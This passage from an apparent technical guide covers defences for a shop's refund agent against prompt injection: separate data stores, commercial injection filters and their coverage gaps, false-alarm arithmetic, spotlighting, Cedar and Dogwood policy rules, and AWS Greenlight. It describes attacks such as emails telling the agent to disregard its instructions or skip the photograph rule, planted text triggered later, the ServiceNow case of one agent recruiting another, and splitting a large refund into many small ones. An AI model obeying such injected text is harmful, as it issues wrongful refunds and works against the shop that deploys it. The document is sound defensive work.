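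The shop should keep its own rules and anything a customer has written in separate data stores. The first holds policy documents. Only a few named employees can edit it, and a second person reviews each change. The second holds past emails, complaints and order notes. Order notes belong there even though employees type them, because employees paste in customers' words. A supplier's manual fits in neither store and should probably have its own, if the agent needs it at all.

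The agent then gets a separate search tool for each store. The policy search never searches customers' text, so it can't return a sentence from an old complaint as a refund rule. The customer search returns only the records of the customer whose identity the shop has verified, and code outside the model supplies that identity.

*Building secure multi-agent systems on Google Cloud*, by Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford, describes a Google design for warranty claims that limits what the agent reading customers' complaints can send to the agent reading the warranty database. The database agent accepts only a serial number, and ordinary code rejects anything that isn't exactly 12 letters and digits, which makes it hard to pass along a persuasive instruction. The database agent returns a short status such as "Covered".

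However, the database agent sends the customer's name and address back through the agent that reads complaints, even though Kannan and colleagues say that agent has no access to personal information. The shop can adopt the design's narrow input without this flaw by having code fetch the address only when it's time to send something.

Separate stores still leave the shop exposed. The customer's email reaches the model directly, so a customer who wants to skip the photograph can ask for that without poisoning either store. A customer can also plant text in one email and trigger it with another weeks later, when the agent looks up their history. The permission filter allows this because the record belongs to that customer. An attacker who takes over a manager's account can edit the policy store. Once passages from both stores are in the prompt, the model may also mistake a customer's claim that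 the policy changed last week for the policy.

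## Screening prompts, documents and tool results

An injection filter can check a customer's email or an order note for signs of an attack before the model reads it. Filters are popular partly because they work without information about the shop's business. But they often check less of an agent's input than a developer would assume, and they miss some attacks and flag some honest customers' messages.

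### From a score to a decision

To build a filter, the provider trains a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, on examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifier scores each new piece of text, and if the score reaches a threshold, the platform or the customer's own code takes some action. The classifier has learned what attacks tend to look like, but it can't determine whether a shopper's kettle is broken or whether the shopper is owed a refund.

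A filter's recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item usually raises both.

The platforms give customers different amounts of control over this trade-off. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns only true or false for whether it detected an attack, so customers have no threshold to adjust. The prompt-attack filter on AWS's Bedrock has four strengths, from none to high. "High" means the strongest filtering on Bedrock, but in Microsoft's filters for hate, violence and similar content it means that the filter flags only the most severe cases, so anyone who uses both platforms could easily misread the setting.

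The usual actions are to block the text, redact part of it, or log the finding and continue. Redaction suits personal data better than injections. On Bedrock, a guardrail gives the same stop reason when it masks a customer's name in a reply as when it blocks the whole reply, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. A harness that checks only the stop reason would discard a usable email. The detailed trace shows which happened, but it also contains the unmasked name, so the shop should keep traces out of its ordinary logs.

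Blocking has worse side effects for an agent than for a chatbot. If Foundry detects an injection in a tool's response, the agent stops immediately. According to Microsoft, if a filter flags a tool call, the agent doesn't make the call and does nothing more until the next user input. A person in a chat window would notice and rephrase the question. The refund agent's customer would get no reply, so the harness needs to pass any stopped email to an employee. An attacker who can edit a shared policy document could also stop the agent deliberately, by adding text that sets off the filter whenever a search returns that passage.

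### What the filters look for

AWS says its filter detects jailbreaks, prompt injections and, in the Standard tier, attempts to make the model reveal its instructions. AWS defines all three as user prompts and has no separate category for commands hidden in documents.

The filter needs tags because it focuses on the user. An attack often resembles a system instruction, since both may tell the model what role to play and what to do. Without tags, the filter could not distinguish the shop's own instructions from a customer's attempt to replace them.

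Microsoft has a separate filter for documents, which looks for commands to falsify information, steal or delete data, spread malware or defraud the user, among other things. The false refund fits this list awkwardly, because the sender of the email is the agent's user and the victim is the shop. The shop can find out whether the filter catches such an email only by testing it.

Attackers can also disguise their text by encoding it. Microsoft lists this as an attack that Prompt Shields recognises. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails instead lets encoded text through to the model and checks the model's response. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that trying to decode every input would slow the service down and flag harmless material such as product codes.

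That is sensible for a chatbot, where the harm is in the answer. It is much weaker for an agent, whose harmful output may be a refund call containing an ordinary order number and sum. No filter for harmful text would flag it. AWS also lets customers forbid encoded text. The shop could probably do so, since few people encode their complaints, but it should first check that the rule doesn't block tracking numbers.

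### Which text reaches each filter

The table compares what the three injection filters read when a customer has set them up for an agent.

| Text | Microsoft's Prompt Shields | Bedrock's prompt-attack filter | Model Armor at Google's Agent Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's email | Yes: direct attacks by default, document attacks if the customer adds the control | Yes, if the model call names the guardrail; InvokeModel also needs tags | Only for agents built with Google's development kit and called through one streaming method |
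| Tool results | In preview, for supported tools | Not through a guardrail on a Converse call; yes at the gateway or through a separate check | Yes for MCP tools, unless the traffic is streamed |
| Values in a tool call | No | Not through a guardrail on a Converse call; yes at the gateway or through a separate check | Yes for MCP tools, unless the traffic is streamed |
| Tool descriptions | No | Not through a guardrail on a Converse call | No |
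| After a detection | The agent stops | The customer's fixed message replaces the model's answer | The client gets an error, or the gateway ends the connection |

Bedrock's gap is the easiest to miss. Through the Converse interface, a guardrail checks all the ordinary text in messages by default, without tags. But AWS says that it skips tool results, tool definitions and the values in tool calls. If the shop attaches a guardrail to the refund agent's model, the guardrail checks the customer's email but not the order notes and policy passages that arrive as tool results. *Bedrock GuardrailsだけでAIエージェントは守れるの？*, by the developer manaty (2026), quotes an AWS warning that the filter for personal data has the same gap. The filter therefore won't stop the agent from putting one customer's details into a tool call made for another.

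Converse also has an optional marker, called guardContent, for text that the guardrail should check. Once a developer marks any part of the messages, the guardrail checks only the marked parts. A developer who marks the email to make sure the guardrail checks it would therefore turn off checking for everything else, although AWS says some filters, such as a list of banned words, may still check unmarked text. The trace can reveal this mistake because it reports both the number of characters the guardrail checked and the total. In AWS's sample, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters.

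On Microsoft's platform, which text is screened depends on whether the developer calls a model directly or uses an agent. For direct calls through Chat Completions, the safety system checks the latest user message and any text between document markers for attacks. Microsoft tells developers to escape the document's special characters, such as line breaks and accented letters, so that the system can parse it. An email containing the name José would be a good test of the escaping.

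Microsoft defines four intervention points where a guardrail can act on an agent: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Prompt Shields checks the user's input for direct attacks, and both the user's input and the tool's response for document attacks. At the tool call, a guardrail can run other filters, such as the one for hateful content. This would rarely help the shop, because a wrongful refund call contains no hateful words or commands. Microsoft's task adherence control is meant to check whether the call fits the agent's task.

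According to Google Cloud, Agent Gateway can send traffic between the customer and the agent, and between the agent and its tools, to Google's filter, Model Armor. For traffic between the customer and the agent, Model Armor screens only the requests and responses of the streamQuery method, and only for agents that use Google's Agent Development Kit, so an agent built with LangChain gets no screening of that traffic.

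Model Armor screens MCP tool calls, their results and the error messages that tools return, since a malicious tool's author could hide an injection in an error message. It does not screen streamed MCP traffic or any search that doesn't run over MCP or another supported protocol.

Model Armor also doesn't read the list of tools that an MCP server sends to the agent, so it doesn't check the tools' descriptions. Bedrock's Converse guardrail skips descriptions too, and Foundry has no intervention point for them, so someone at the organisation should read each tool's description before connecting the tool and again whenever the description changes.

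### Adding a check after a tool runs

On Bedrock, one remedy is to run guardrails at the AgentCore gateway, where AWS can apply them as part of a policy. The other is to call a filter from the agent's own code. In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced InvokeGuardrailChecks for this purpose.

With the older ApplyGuardrail service, a developer first creates a guardrail with fixed settings, and the service determines what to block. With InvokeGuardrailChecks, the developer sends text and names the checks to run on it, and the service only returns scores. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the agent's code can call InvokeGuardrailChecks at any point, including just after a tool returns a result. At launch it ran in seven regions, and only Stockholm was in the European Union.

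Each score is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. For prompt attacks, AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* says that the score measures how severe the content is, not how certain the classifier is. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance that the email is an attack. AWS's sample code stops the agent when a prompt attack scores 0.8 or more. Another sample, for harmful content, blocks content that scores 0.8 or more and sends content that scores 0.4 or 0.6 to a person. AWS suggests that a financial company might start blocking at 0.4.

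This sample code checks the user's message for prompt attacks, but it checks tool results only for violence, hate and personal data, so an injection in an order note would pass. The developer has to add the prompt-attack check after each tool call. Each message also needs a role, such as user or assistant, to give the check context. AWS's examples label tool output as "user" in one place and "assistant" in another, so it's unclear which to use. The shop should send the same test injection under both labels and see which one the check detects.

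The code that AWS published in August 2026 for adding guardrails around tool calls probably doesn't check tool results for injections. It sends each result through the guardrail under the policies for model output, but the documented settings for the prompt-attack filter cover input only. Sending the results under the input policies should fix this. The code also checks the values in a tool call only if they are plain strings, so it skips numbers and anything inside a list.

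### Checks that use earlier messages

Filters often check one message at a time. Microsoft's filter for Chat Completions scans the latest user message, and AWS suggests that developers may want to check only the current input, since the guardrail may already have checked earlier ones. An attacker can exploit this by spreading an attack over several messages that each look harmless.

On 29 November 2026, Amazon announced two checks that take the earlier conversation into account. They are in gated preview in two US regions, open only to customers AWS has approved. According to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), the application sends its system instructions and the earlier turns along with the new text, and the service picks out the parts that matter for judging it.

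The first check looks for prompt attacks. It should use context to avoid flagging normal instructions, such as a programmer telling a coding agent to ignore generated files, which might set off a filter that looks only at the word "ignore". Context should also help it catch attacks that build up over several turns or hide in tool results.

The second check covers security threats in prompts and tool calls. It flags connections to addresses that Amazon knows to be malicious, commands that could expose passwords or gain extra privileges, and calls that break a security principle given what has happened in the session. The application can then stop the call, log it or ask the user to confirm it.

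For the refund agent, asking the user would be pointless, because the user may be the attacker. The prompt-attack check looks more useful, especially because it reads the system instructions and might detect an email that tries to cancel the rule about photographs. But it covers only what the application sends, so if the shop starts a new session for every email, the check won't connect this week's message with last week's unless the shop supplies both. Amazon has given no figures for how much either check improves detection or reduces false alarms, so the only argument for them so far is that the idea makes sense.

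### Marking text with spotlighting

Spotlighting changes untrusted text, rather than classifying it, to help the model distinguish it from instructions. Ordinary markers show only where a document begins and ends, while spotlighting alters all the text in between to provide what Microsoft calls a "continuous signal of provenance".

Microsoft's version converts documents to base-64, a standard way of writing data with 64 characters. An order note becomes a long string of seemingly random letters and digits. A capable model can still decode the note and use its facts, but the encoded text no longer reads like instructions. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer the source of text more from its style than from its tags. It also suggests a weakness, since the model has to recover the original wording to use it, and that wording may then influence the model as it would have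 without the encoding.

Microsoft researchers introduced spotlighting in March 2024. In their experiments with GPT models, it cut the success rate of indirect injections from over 50% to below 2% without making the models worse at their tasks. Those figures are out of date because they come from older models and from attacks that didn't take spotlighting into account. Researchers have since bypassed it far more often with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence.

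Base-64 encoding also makes a text about a third longer, and the number of tokens usually grows by more than that, because models have single tokens for common words but not for random-looking strings. Microsoft doesn't charge for spotlighting itself but warns that the extra tokens cost money and can push a large document over the model's input limit. The model also occasionally mentions the encoding in its answer, which would puzzle a customer who didn't know about it.

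Microsoft leaves spotlighting off by default. Spotlighting only changes the text, so the shop could do it in its own harness on any platform, even for a Foundry agent, which can't use Microsoft's version. The injection filter would then have to scan each tool result before the harness encodes it, or the filter would get only the encoded string.

Microsoft's announcement could also mislead customers, because it describes spotlighting partly as a detector. Its sample response identifies an injected sentence and rates it as high risk. The current guide describes only the encoding, which does not alert anyone to an attack or record it.

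### What tests of commercial filters found

The Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud guides to these filters explain what the filters check but don't give recall or false positive rates. Independent tests could provide those rates, but the best-known tests are old.

In a February 2025 benchmark, Azure AI Content Safety, the Microsoft service that includes Prompt Shields, caught 58.5% of attacks in unfamiliar data (recall), and 88% of the items it flagged were attacks (precision). An April 2025 study showed that attackers could get past commercial filters by changing how an attack was written while keeping its meaning. Providers can retrain a filter without changing its name, so neither result is a reliable guide to the versions on sale in December 2026.

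Precision figures like 0.88 also mislead readers because precision depends on the share of attacks in the test set. If half the prompts in a test were attacks, a recall of 0.585 and a precision of 0.88 would imply a false positive rate of about 8%. If the same filter were applied to real traffic in which one item in 10,000 was an attack, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be genuine.

### Why most alarms are false

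Even a much better filter has this problem. Suppose a filter has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The refund agent's tools return a million results, and attackers have planted injections in 100 of them. All these figures are invented, but the two rates would be respectable for a classifier.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected results | 90 | 10 | 100 |
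| Harmless results | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 90 attacks, misses 10 and flags about 10,000 harmless results. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

where *p* is the share of items that are attacks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate. When attacks are rare, *p* is tiny and the false positive rate dominates the result. Raising the recall to 100% would add only 10 real alarms to the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

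The shop handles 100,000 emails a month with four tool calls each, so it would reach a million tool results in two and a half months. That means about 4,000 false alarms a month, or some 130 a day. If an employee spent one minute on each, checking them would take more than two hours a day and find roughly one real attack. People who see more than a hundred false alarms for every real one also tend to stop looking closely, so the employee could miss that attack too.

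The errors add up within each email too. If each of four tool results has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 3.9% of harmless emails will set off at least one. On Foundry, where a detection stops the agent, about one honest customer in 25 would have to wait for an employee.

### Choosing a threshold and an action

The shop could raise the threshold. Suppose this cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and recall to 70%. The filter would then flag about 1,000 harmless results instead of 10,000, but it would miss 30 attacks instead of 10. Whether this is better depends on how much harm a missed attack can do. If fixed rules already limit refunds and recipients, 20 more missed attacks may do less harm than 9,000 more interruptions. But if the filter is the only protection, the shop has no good setting.

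It usually helps more to make each false alarm less disruptive. When the filter flags an email, the harness could take away the refund tool for that email and still let the agent answer the customer's question. Someone who only wanted to know where their parcel was wouldn't notice, and an employee would only need to handle flagged emails that ask for money. Amazon's new service suits this approach because it leaves the action to the shop's code, whereas Foundry's agent guardrails always block.

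Microsoft also suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning to reduce false alarms. This is reasonable for the shop's policy store but not for its order notes.

The shop can estimate its own false positive rate before launch by running the filter over old emails and tool results it knows are harmless. A thousand items are enough to notice a rate of 1%, which would produce about ten flags, but much lower rates take more data to detect. If the filter flags nothing in 3,000 items, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. On Foundry, the shop would have to run this test on the model, where a guardrail can record a detection without blocking. It would also have to paste the old tool results into the prompt as documents.

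Guardrails can add more delay than Microsoft estimates for its own. AWS's sample trace shows a guardrail taking 240 milliseconds to check one short message. To save time, AWS recommends quick fixed checks where possible, such as whether an order number has the right format, and a classifier only for text that needs one. Bedrock can also stream a model's answer while the guardrail is still checking it. This hides the delay, but the user may read text that the guardrail later rejects.

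### What a filter is still good for

A filter with 90% recall gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 65%. An attacker who learns from each failure will probably do better.

The attacker's failed attempts help the shop, however, because they would set off nine alarms on average before the first success. A single alarm is very weak evidence of an attack when over 99% are false, but several from one sender within a week are unusual. The shop should therefore count flags by sender and review the clusters. Some clusters will still be innocent, because a customer whose writing confuses the filter once is likely to confuse it again. Attackers can also switch to new addresses. Even so, an employee can properly read a few dozen clusters, but not 4,000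 separate flags.

Filters also stop crude attacks using few resources. Many attackers copy text that has worked elsewhere, and a classifier trained on known attacks is likely to recognise it. Filters can also act where nobody has written a rule. For example, an employee assistant that summarises documents and drafts messages has so many legitimate uses that its owner can't list every permitted action in advance.

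If a customer who wants to skip the photograph emails the refund agent and plainly tells it to disregard its instructions, a filter might block the email. The filter would be much less likely to flag a polite claim that the photograph is already on file. The shop needn't depend on a filter here, because ordinary code can check whether a photograph exists before the refund goes through.

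## Limiting which tool calls the agent may make

A policy rule is a fixed rule outside the model that permits or forbids a tool call based on who is requesting it, which tool they want to use and what values they pass to it. Like the code that checks for a photograph, it works because text in an email can't change the rule.

Suppose an injection succeeds and the refund agent requests a refund of €400. The request reaches the gateway as a tool name and a few values. If the limit is €50, the gateway compares the two amounts and rejects the request. The gateway never reads the attacker's text, so the text can change the amount requested but not how the gateway applies the limit.

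CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda making the same argument, provided that every relevant action passes through the checkpoint and the connected tools work as described. The values the rule compares must also be reliable, and this third condition causes most of the trouble in practice because the model supplies many of them.

### One refund request at the gateway

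The model has decided to refund €45 for the broken kettle. On Amazon's platform, the request then goes through these steps.

1. The harness sends the request to the gateway with a token, a signed credential that shows which account is calling. The gateway checks that the token is genuine and current. If the agent is acting for a user, the token can identify the user too. The harness has to get the token from the login system and never from the model's output, or an injected agent could claim to be a manager.
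2. The gateway gives the caller's identity, the tool's name and the values to the policy engine, which holds the shop's rules.
3. The engine works out which rules match. It allows the call if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.
4. If the engine allows the call, the gateway runs the refund function with credentials that the agent never sees. If not, the model gets an error and may try something else.
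5. The gateway logs the decision either way.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that the service checks every request that goes through a gateway. That statement doesn't cover requests that take another route.

### Whose rights the agent uses

Least privilege is the security principle that an account should have only the permissions it needs. To apply it to an agent, the company has to give the agent its own account. If the agent uses a developer's account, it can do everything the developer can, and the logs won't show which of them took a given action.

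Microsoft Entra Agent ID puts agents in the same directory as a company's employees, where an administrator can review their permissions or disable their accounts. AgentCore Identity and Google's Agent Identity do a similar job. Customers should check that each agent has its own identity. When Microsoft brought the feature to Foundry, agents under development in the same project shared an identity, so a permission meant for one went to all of them.

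An agent can use its identity to act for a user or to act with its own rights. When it acts for a user, its token limits it to what that user may do. This suits an employee's assistant, because if a junior clerk can't open the payroll, the clerk's assistant can't either. When no employee is present, the agent usually acts with its own rights.

The refund agent has to act with its own rights, because customers have no accounts in the shop's directory and aren't entitled to issue refunds. This makes the agent a confused deputy of the kind David C describes, since anyone who can persuade it can use its right to refund any order. The shop therefore has to limit refunds to the customer's own orders. Once the customer has logged in on the website, the harness can attach their customer number to the session, and the refund function can refuse any order that belongs to someone else.

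An agent that acts with a user's rights can expose those rights to an attacker. If an injection reaches an assistant while it is working for the finance director, the attacker can use the finance director's rights.

### How one ServiceNow agent could recruit another

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described an attack of this kind on Now Assist, ServiceNow's family of AI agents. An attacker with few permissions writes instructions into a field of a record, such as a support ticket. Later, a more senior employee asks an agent to do something harmless with that record. The agent reads the planted text and calls a second, more powerful agent, which can change records, copy data or send emails.

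Three defaults made this possible. ServiceNow put a customer's agents in the same team, where they could call on each other. It let the others discover each agent as soon as the customer published it. Its default language models also supported the discovery feature. The agents ran with the rights of the employee who had started the conversation, not those of the person who had written the text. AppOmni found that the attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt-injection protection turned on.

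ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Its description was fair, but the intended behaviour was itself the problem. The employee was allowed to change those records and the second agent existed to change them, so a check on either would have passed. Someone reviewing the first agent would have found a short list of harmless tools, but that agent could also do anything that any agent within its reach could do.

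AppOmni recommended splitting agents into separate teams by duty, having a person supervise the powerful ones, and monitoring what they do. Separate teams apply least privilege by limiting which other agents each agent can find. If the shop later adds an agent that edits customer accounts, the refund agent shouldn't be able to find it.

### Approved servers and tools

An allowlist names what an agent may use and excludes everything else. For MCP, the list can name whole servers or individual tools. Approving a whole server also approves any tools its owner adds later. A company that approves a parcel carrier's server for tracking might later find that the server can also redirect parcels. In Foundry, a developer who connects an MCP server can list the tools the agent may use, but without this optional list the agent can use everything the server offers.

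On AgentCore, a new tool should be unavailable until someone writes a rule for it, because the policy engine refuses any call that no rule permits. An overly broad rule removes this protection. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* illustrates the default with a rule that permits any caller to take any action if the amount is at most 1,000. That rule is fine for teaching, but on a live gateway it would also permit calls to a money-transfer tool added later, as long as each transfer was no more than 1,000.

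An allowlist also keeps permitting a tool after the tool's maintainer rewrites its description or code, because the name stays the same. The shop should therefore record which version it reviewed.

Tool inputs should be limited too. AWS's sample refund tool takes an order number, an amount and an optional reason. It has no field for a card or bank account, so even a model compromised by prompt injection can't use it to send the money to a new one. Leaving out the field is often better than writing a rule about which cards are acceptable, because the rule could contain mistakes.

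### Writing the €50 rule in Cedar

AgentCore Policy uses Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Each Cedar rule begins with permit or forbid and then names a principal (who is asking), an action (here, which tool) and a resource (here, which gateway). Conditions can follow. The shop's cap might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
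  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<address of the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "shop-agent" &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 5000
};
```

The principal is an account that has logged in with a token, and its tags hold facts from that token. `context.input` holds the values the model wrote. The €50 limit is written as 5000 because the shop counts in cents, since Cedar's ordinary comparisons work on whole numbers. If the refund function counted in euros, the same rule would allow a refund of €5,000.

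If a colleague adds a second rule that lets the same account refund up to €500, the €50 cap no longer has any effect, because one matching permit is enough to allow a refund. A forbid rule prevents this, since in Cedar a single matching forbid overrides any number of permits. The shop can therefore use permits for what each account normally does and a forbid rule to block refunds above the limit that nobody should exceed.

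Forbid rules are also useful in an emergency. AWS shows one without conditions that disables a single tool, and another that disables all of them. During an attack, the shop could stop refunds within minutes, without first finding and editing the permit rules, and let the agent keep answering questions about parcels.

A permit or forbid rule that contains an error usually matches nothing. Staff quickly notice a faulty permit because the agent can't work, but with a faulty forbid the agent keeps working without the protection. AWS's own example contains an error of this kind. Its rules name a target called RefundTarget, with three underscores before the tool's name, as the format requires, but the gateway it then builds has a target called RefundTool, and the test calls use two underscores. As written, neither the permit nor the emergency shutdown rule would match those calls.

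Missing values can cause the same failure, because Cedar skips a whole rule when its condition refers to something absent. Suppose the shop forbids refunds whose reason is "goodwill". The reason is optional in AWS's tool, so an agent that leaves it out avoids the rule. AWS advises checking that a tag exists before reading it, and the shop should do the same for optional inputs.

Requiring a field in the request doesn't solve the photograph problem, because the rule checks only that the field is present. AWS shows how to forbid an insurance claim unless the request includes a description, and the shop could likewise forbid a refund unless the request includes a photograph's file number. But the model writes the request, and an injected model can write any number, so only code that looks up the file can establish that the photograph exists.

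People who don't know Cedar can write a rule in English, and the service will generate candidate rules from it. It checks them against the tool's inputs and uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to detect rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. The English still has to be exact, and AWS warns against words such as "reasonable". One AWS sample allows refunds below $500 but doesn't specify who may issue them, which should be decided before the rule goes live.

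AWS recommends running new rules in log-only mode first. In this mode, the gateway records the calls it would have refused but lets every call through, so the shop can see which legitimate refunds a rule would block. Someone then has to switch the gateway to enforcement.

### Two hundred refunds of €45

The €50 rule checks each call separately, so it blocks a request for €400 but allows an injected agent to request €45 two hundred times, for a total of €9,000. The attacker needs enough orders to refund, but order numbers are often easy to guess, and a single order is enough if the refund function allows repeated refunds on it.

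AgentCore Policy can also use rules written in Dogwood, an open-source language whose conditions can refer to earlier calls in the same session. According to AWS, a Dogwood rule can require an approval before a transfer, block an action after a set number of uses or keep a running total under a budget. With a budget of €50 per session, the agent can issue one €45 refund but not a second.

But the total covers only one session. If the harness starts a new session for each email, which is the natural design for an inbox, the total resets to zero each time, even if one attacker sends 200 emails. The shop therefore needs a total that lasts across sessions, and the refund function is a sensible place to keep it. The table shows the most an attacker could take in a day if the function also stops at €5,000.

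| What the injected agent attempts | €50 cap per refund | Cap and €50 per session | Cap, session total and €5,000 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refund of €400 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| 200 refunds of €45 from one email | €9,000 | €45 | €45 |
| 200 emails, each causing one refund of €45 | €9,000 | €9,000 | €4,995 |
| One refund of €45 to the wrong person | €45 | €45 | €45 |

These limits also affect honest customers. Someone with two broken items, at €45 and €30, gets one refund from the agent and has to wait for an employee to issue the other. The daily limit is harder to set. Suppose one email in twenty leads to a refund, averaging €20. The shop's 100,000 emails a month then lead to about €3,300 of genuine refunds a day. A limit of €5,000 leaves room for busy days, but an attacker could use up the remainder with 37 refunds and block honest customers' refunds until midnight. It would be better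 for the function to pass refunds over the daily limit to an employee than to reject them.

A smaller total for each customer would reduce both problems, provided the customer number comes from the login. If the model supplies the number, the attacker can change it with every call.

A limit on totals doesn't stop the refund in the last row of the table. The sum is small, the order is real and the agent has permission, but the refund is wrong because the kettle isn't broken or the customer already received a replacement. A rule can catch this only if code can read the relevant fact, so it could check the order database for a replacement but couldn't check whether the kettle works.

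### Filter scores as conditions

A Dogwood rule can also use the score from a guardrail. The shop could allow refunds up to €50 but forbid them when the prompt-attack score is 0.4 or more. The rule is fixed, but the filter's mistakes carry over to its decisions, so it should be used in addition to the cap.

The shop should also check which text the guardrail scores. The suspicious text is in the email, not the refund request, and the harness passes the email to the model without sending it through the tool gateway. A guardrail at the gateway could score the email only if the agent fetched its mail with a tool behind the gateway. Otherwise, the harness has to run the check and withhold the refund tool itself. A label showing that an outsider wrote the text would be a more reliable basis for a rule than a score.

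### Google's and Microsoft's controls

Google's Agent Gateway is broadly similar. It identifies the agent and uses allow and deny policies to control what the agent may reach. These policies can keep the refund agent away from the payroll, but enforcing the €50 cap requires finer rules that Google was still preparing.

Microsoft spreads these controls over several products. Alongside Entra and Foundry's guardrails, Azure API Management, a general gateway for traffic between programs, can stand in front of MCP servers, check tokens and limit how often an agent calls a tool. A rate limit only partly replaces a running total, because it counts calls and not euros. At ten refunds an hour, the attacker could still take the same €9,000 in 20 hours. In April 2026 Microsoft also released the open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, which, like AgentCore Policy, acts as a gatekeeper for an agent's actions,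 according to the analyst Frank Dickson in CBINEWS. A customer who adopts it has to make sure the agent can't reach a tool by another path.

On both platforms, the shop can put the cap and the totals in the refund function, alongside the card rule. A gateway is more useful when a company has dozens of agents, or when it uses someone else's payment tool and can't change the code. With a gateway, the company can keep its rules in one place and change them without releasing new software.

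### What AWS Greenlight adds

A person who reads the €50 rule might not notice that it allows the 200 small refunds. AWS Greenlight, which Amazon released as a preview on 1 December 2026, is supposed to find such gaps before an attacker does.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that a language model drafts rules from materials the customer chooses, such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. People can also state rules in plain language. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to find rules that conflict and routes to resources that the agent shouldn't reach. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Approved rules go to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents, and the agent can't alter them in either place. By default,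 Greenlight denies access to every tool and network destination.

The checking stage distinguishes it from an ordinary gateway. Dickson says that a solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools, looking for one that breaks a rule. For example, a rule might be that no session may pay out more than €50. If the only control in force is a €50 cap on each refund, the solver should find a counterexample almost at once, since two refunds of €45 make €90.

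Now add the running total. Let $T_n$ be the total after $n$ refunds, with $T_0 = 0$, and let the gateway permit a further refund of $a$ euros only if

$$a > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad T_n + a \le 50.$$

The total starts below the €50 limit and no permitted refund can take it over, so it never exceeds €50, however many calls the agent makes and in whatever order. This makes it unnecessary to test particular sequences of refunds. A person can check an argument this short by hand, but a company with forty tools and several hundred rules could not do the same without a machine.

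Greenlight also looks for permissions that are harmless on their own but dangerous in combination because they could allow an action nobody intended (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). The ServiceNow defaults are an example, though AWS has not yet added support for multi-agent systems.

Another advantage Dickson lists is that rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. Dogwood already gives AgentCore Policy that ability, so a customer who wants only a running total doesn't need Greenlight.

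### The case for proof

AWS argues that neither testing nor human review can keep up with agents. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of AWS say that a test covers only the cases its author thought of. An agent chooses its own steps, so it can easily take one that nobody anticipated. The usual alternative is to have a person approve each important action, but *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation.

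*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, used numbers to make the argument. He said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of its steps has only about a 35% chance of finishing a 1,000-step job without one, though the exact figure is nearer 37%. The refund agent takes about four steps per email, so the same error rate would cause errors in roughly 0.4% of emails, or 400 a month.

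The arithmetic is correct, but it supports worrying about agents more than it supports buying Greenlight, because it includes every kind of error and a policy rule prevents only those that break the rule. An agent that misreads a complaint and refunds €20 to someone who wanted a replacement has stayed within every limit. Many of the 400 spoiled emails would probably be errors of this kind.

A guarantee that covers all sequences of calls matters more against attacks than against errors, because an attacker searches for the one sequence that the tests missed. Such a guarantee is worth much more than a high pass rate against an attacker. AWS has used automated reasoning, the method behind these guarantees, in its own services for over a decade, including the one that checks whether a storage bucket is open to the internet.

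### What a proof leaves out

The computer scientist André Platzer objected in IEEE Spectrum that a proof cannot show whether the rule is what the company meant. If the shop wanted to limit refunds to €50 per customer but wrote €50 per session, Greenlight can still prove that the agent will always obey the per-session limit. Dickson similarly says that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right.

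People who work on software proofs say much the same about their field. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what to prove and under which assumptions. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the more basic point that you need a property before you can verify it. Dickson observes that in many companies the rules are in old folders, in a few experienced employees' heads or in exceptions that nobody wrote down. In Bellamkonda's example, which also applies to the shop, finance can set a ceiling on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

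Greenlight is meant to recover unwritten rules from the agent's past behaviour. This could save a lot of work, but it could also turn bad habits into policy. If the agent has been skipping the photograph for months, perhaps because customers have learned what to write, photographs will look optional in the logs. The model that drafts the rules may also read text from customers in those logs. AWS requires a team to approve each proposal, and the review for the refund agent should be thorough.

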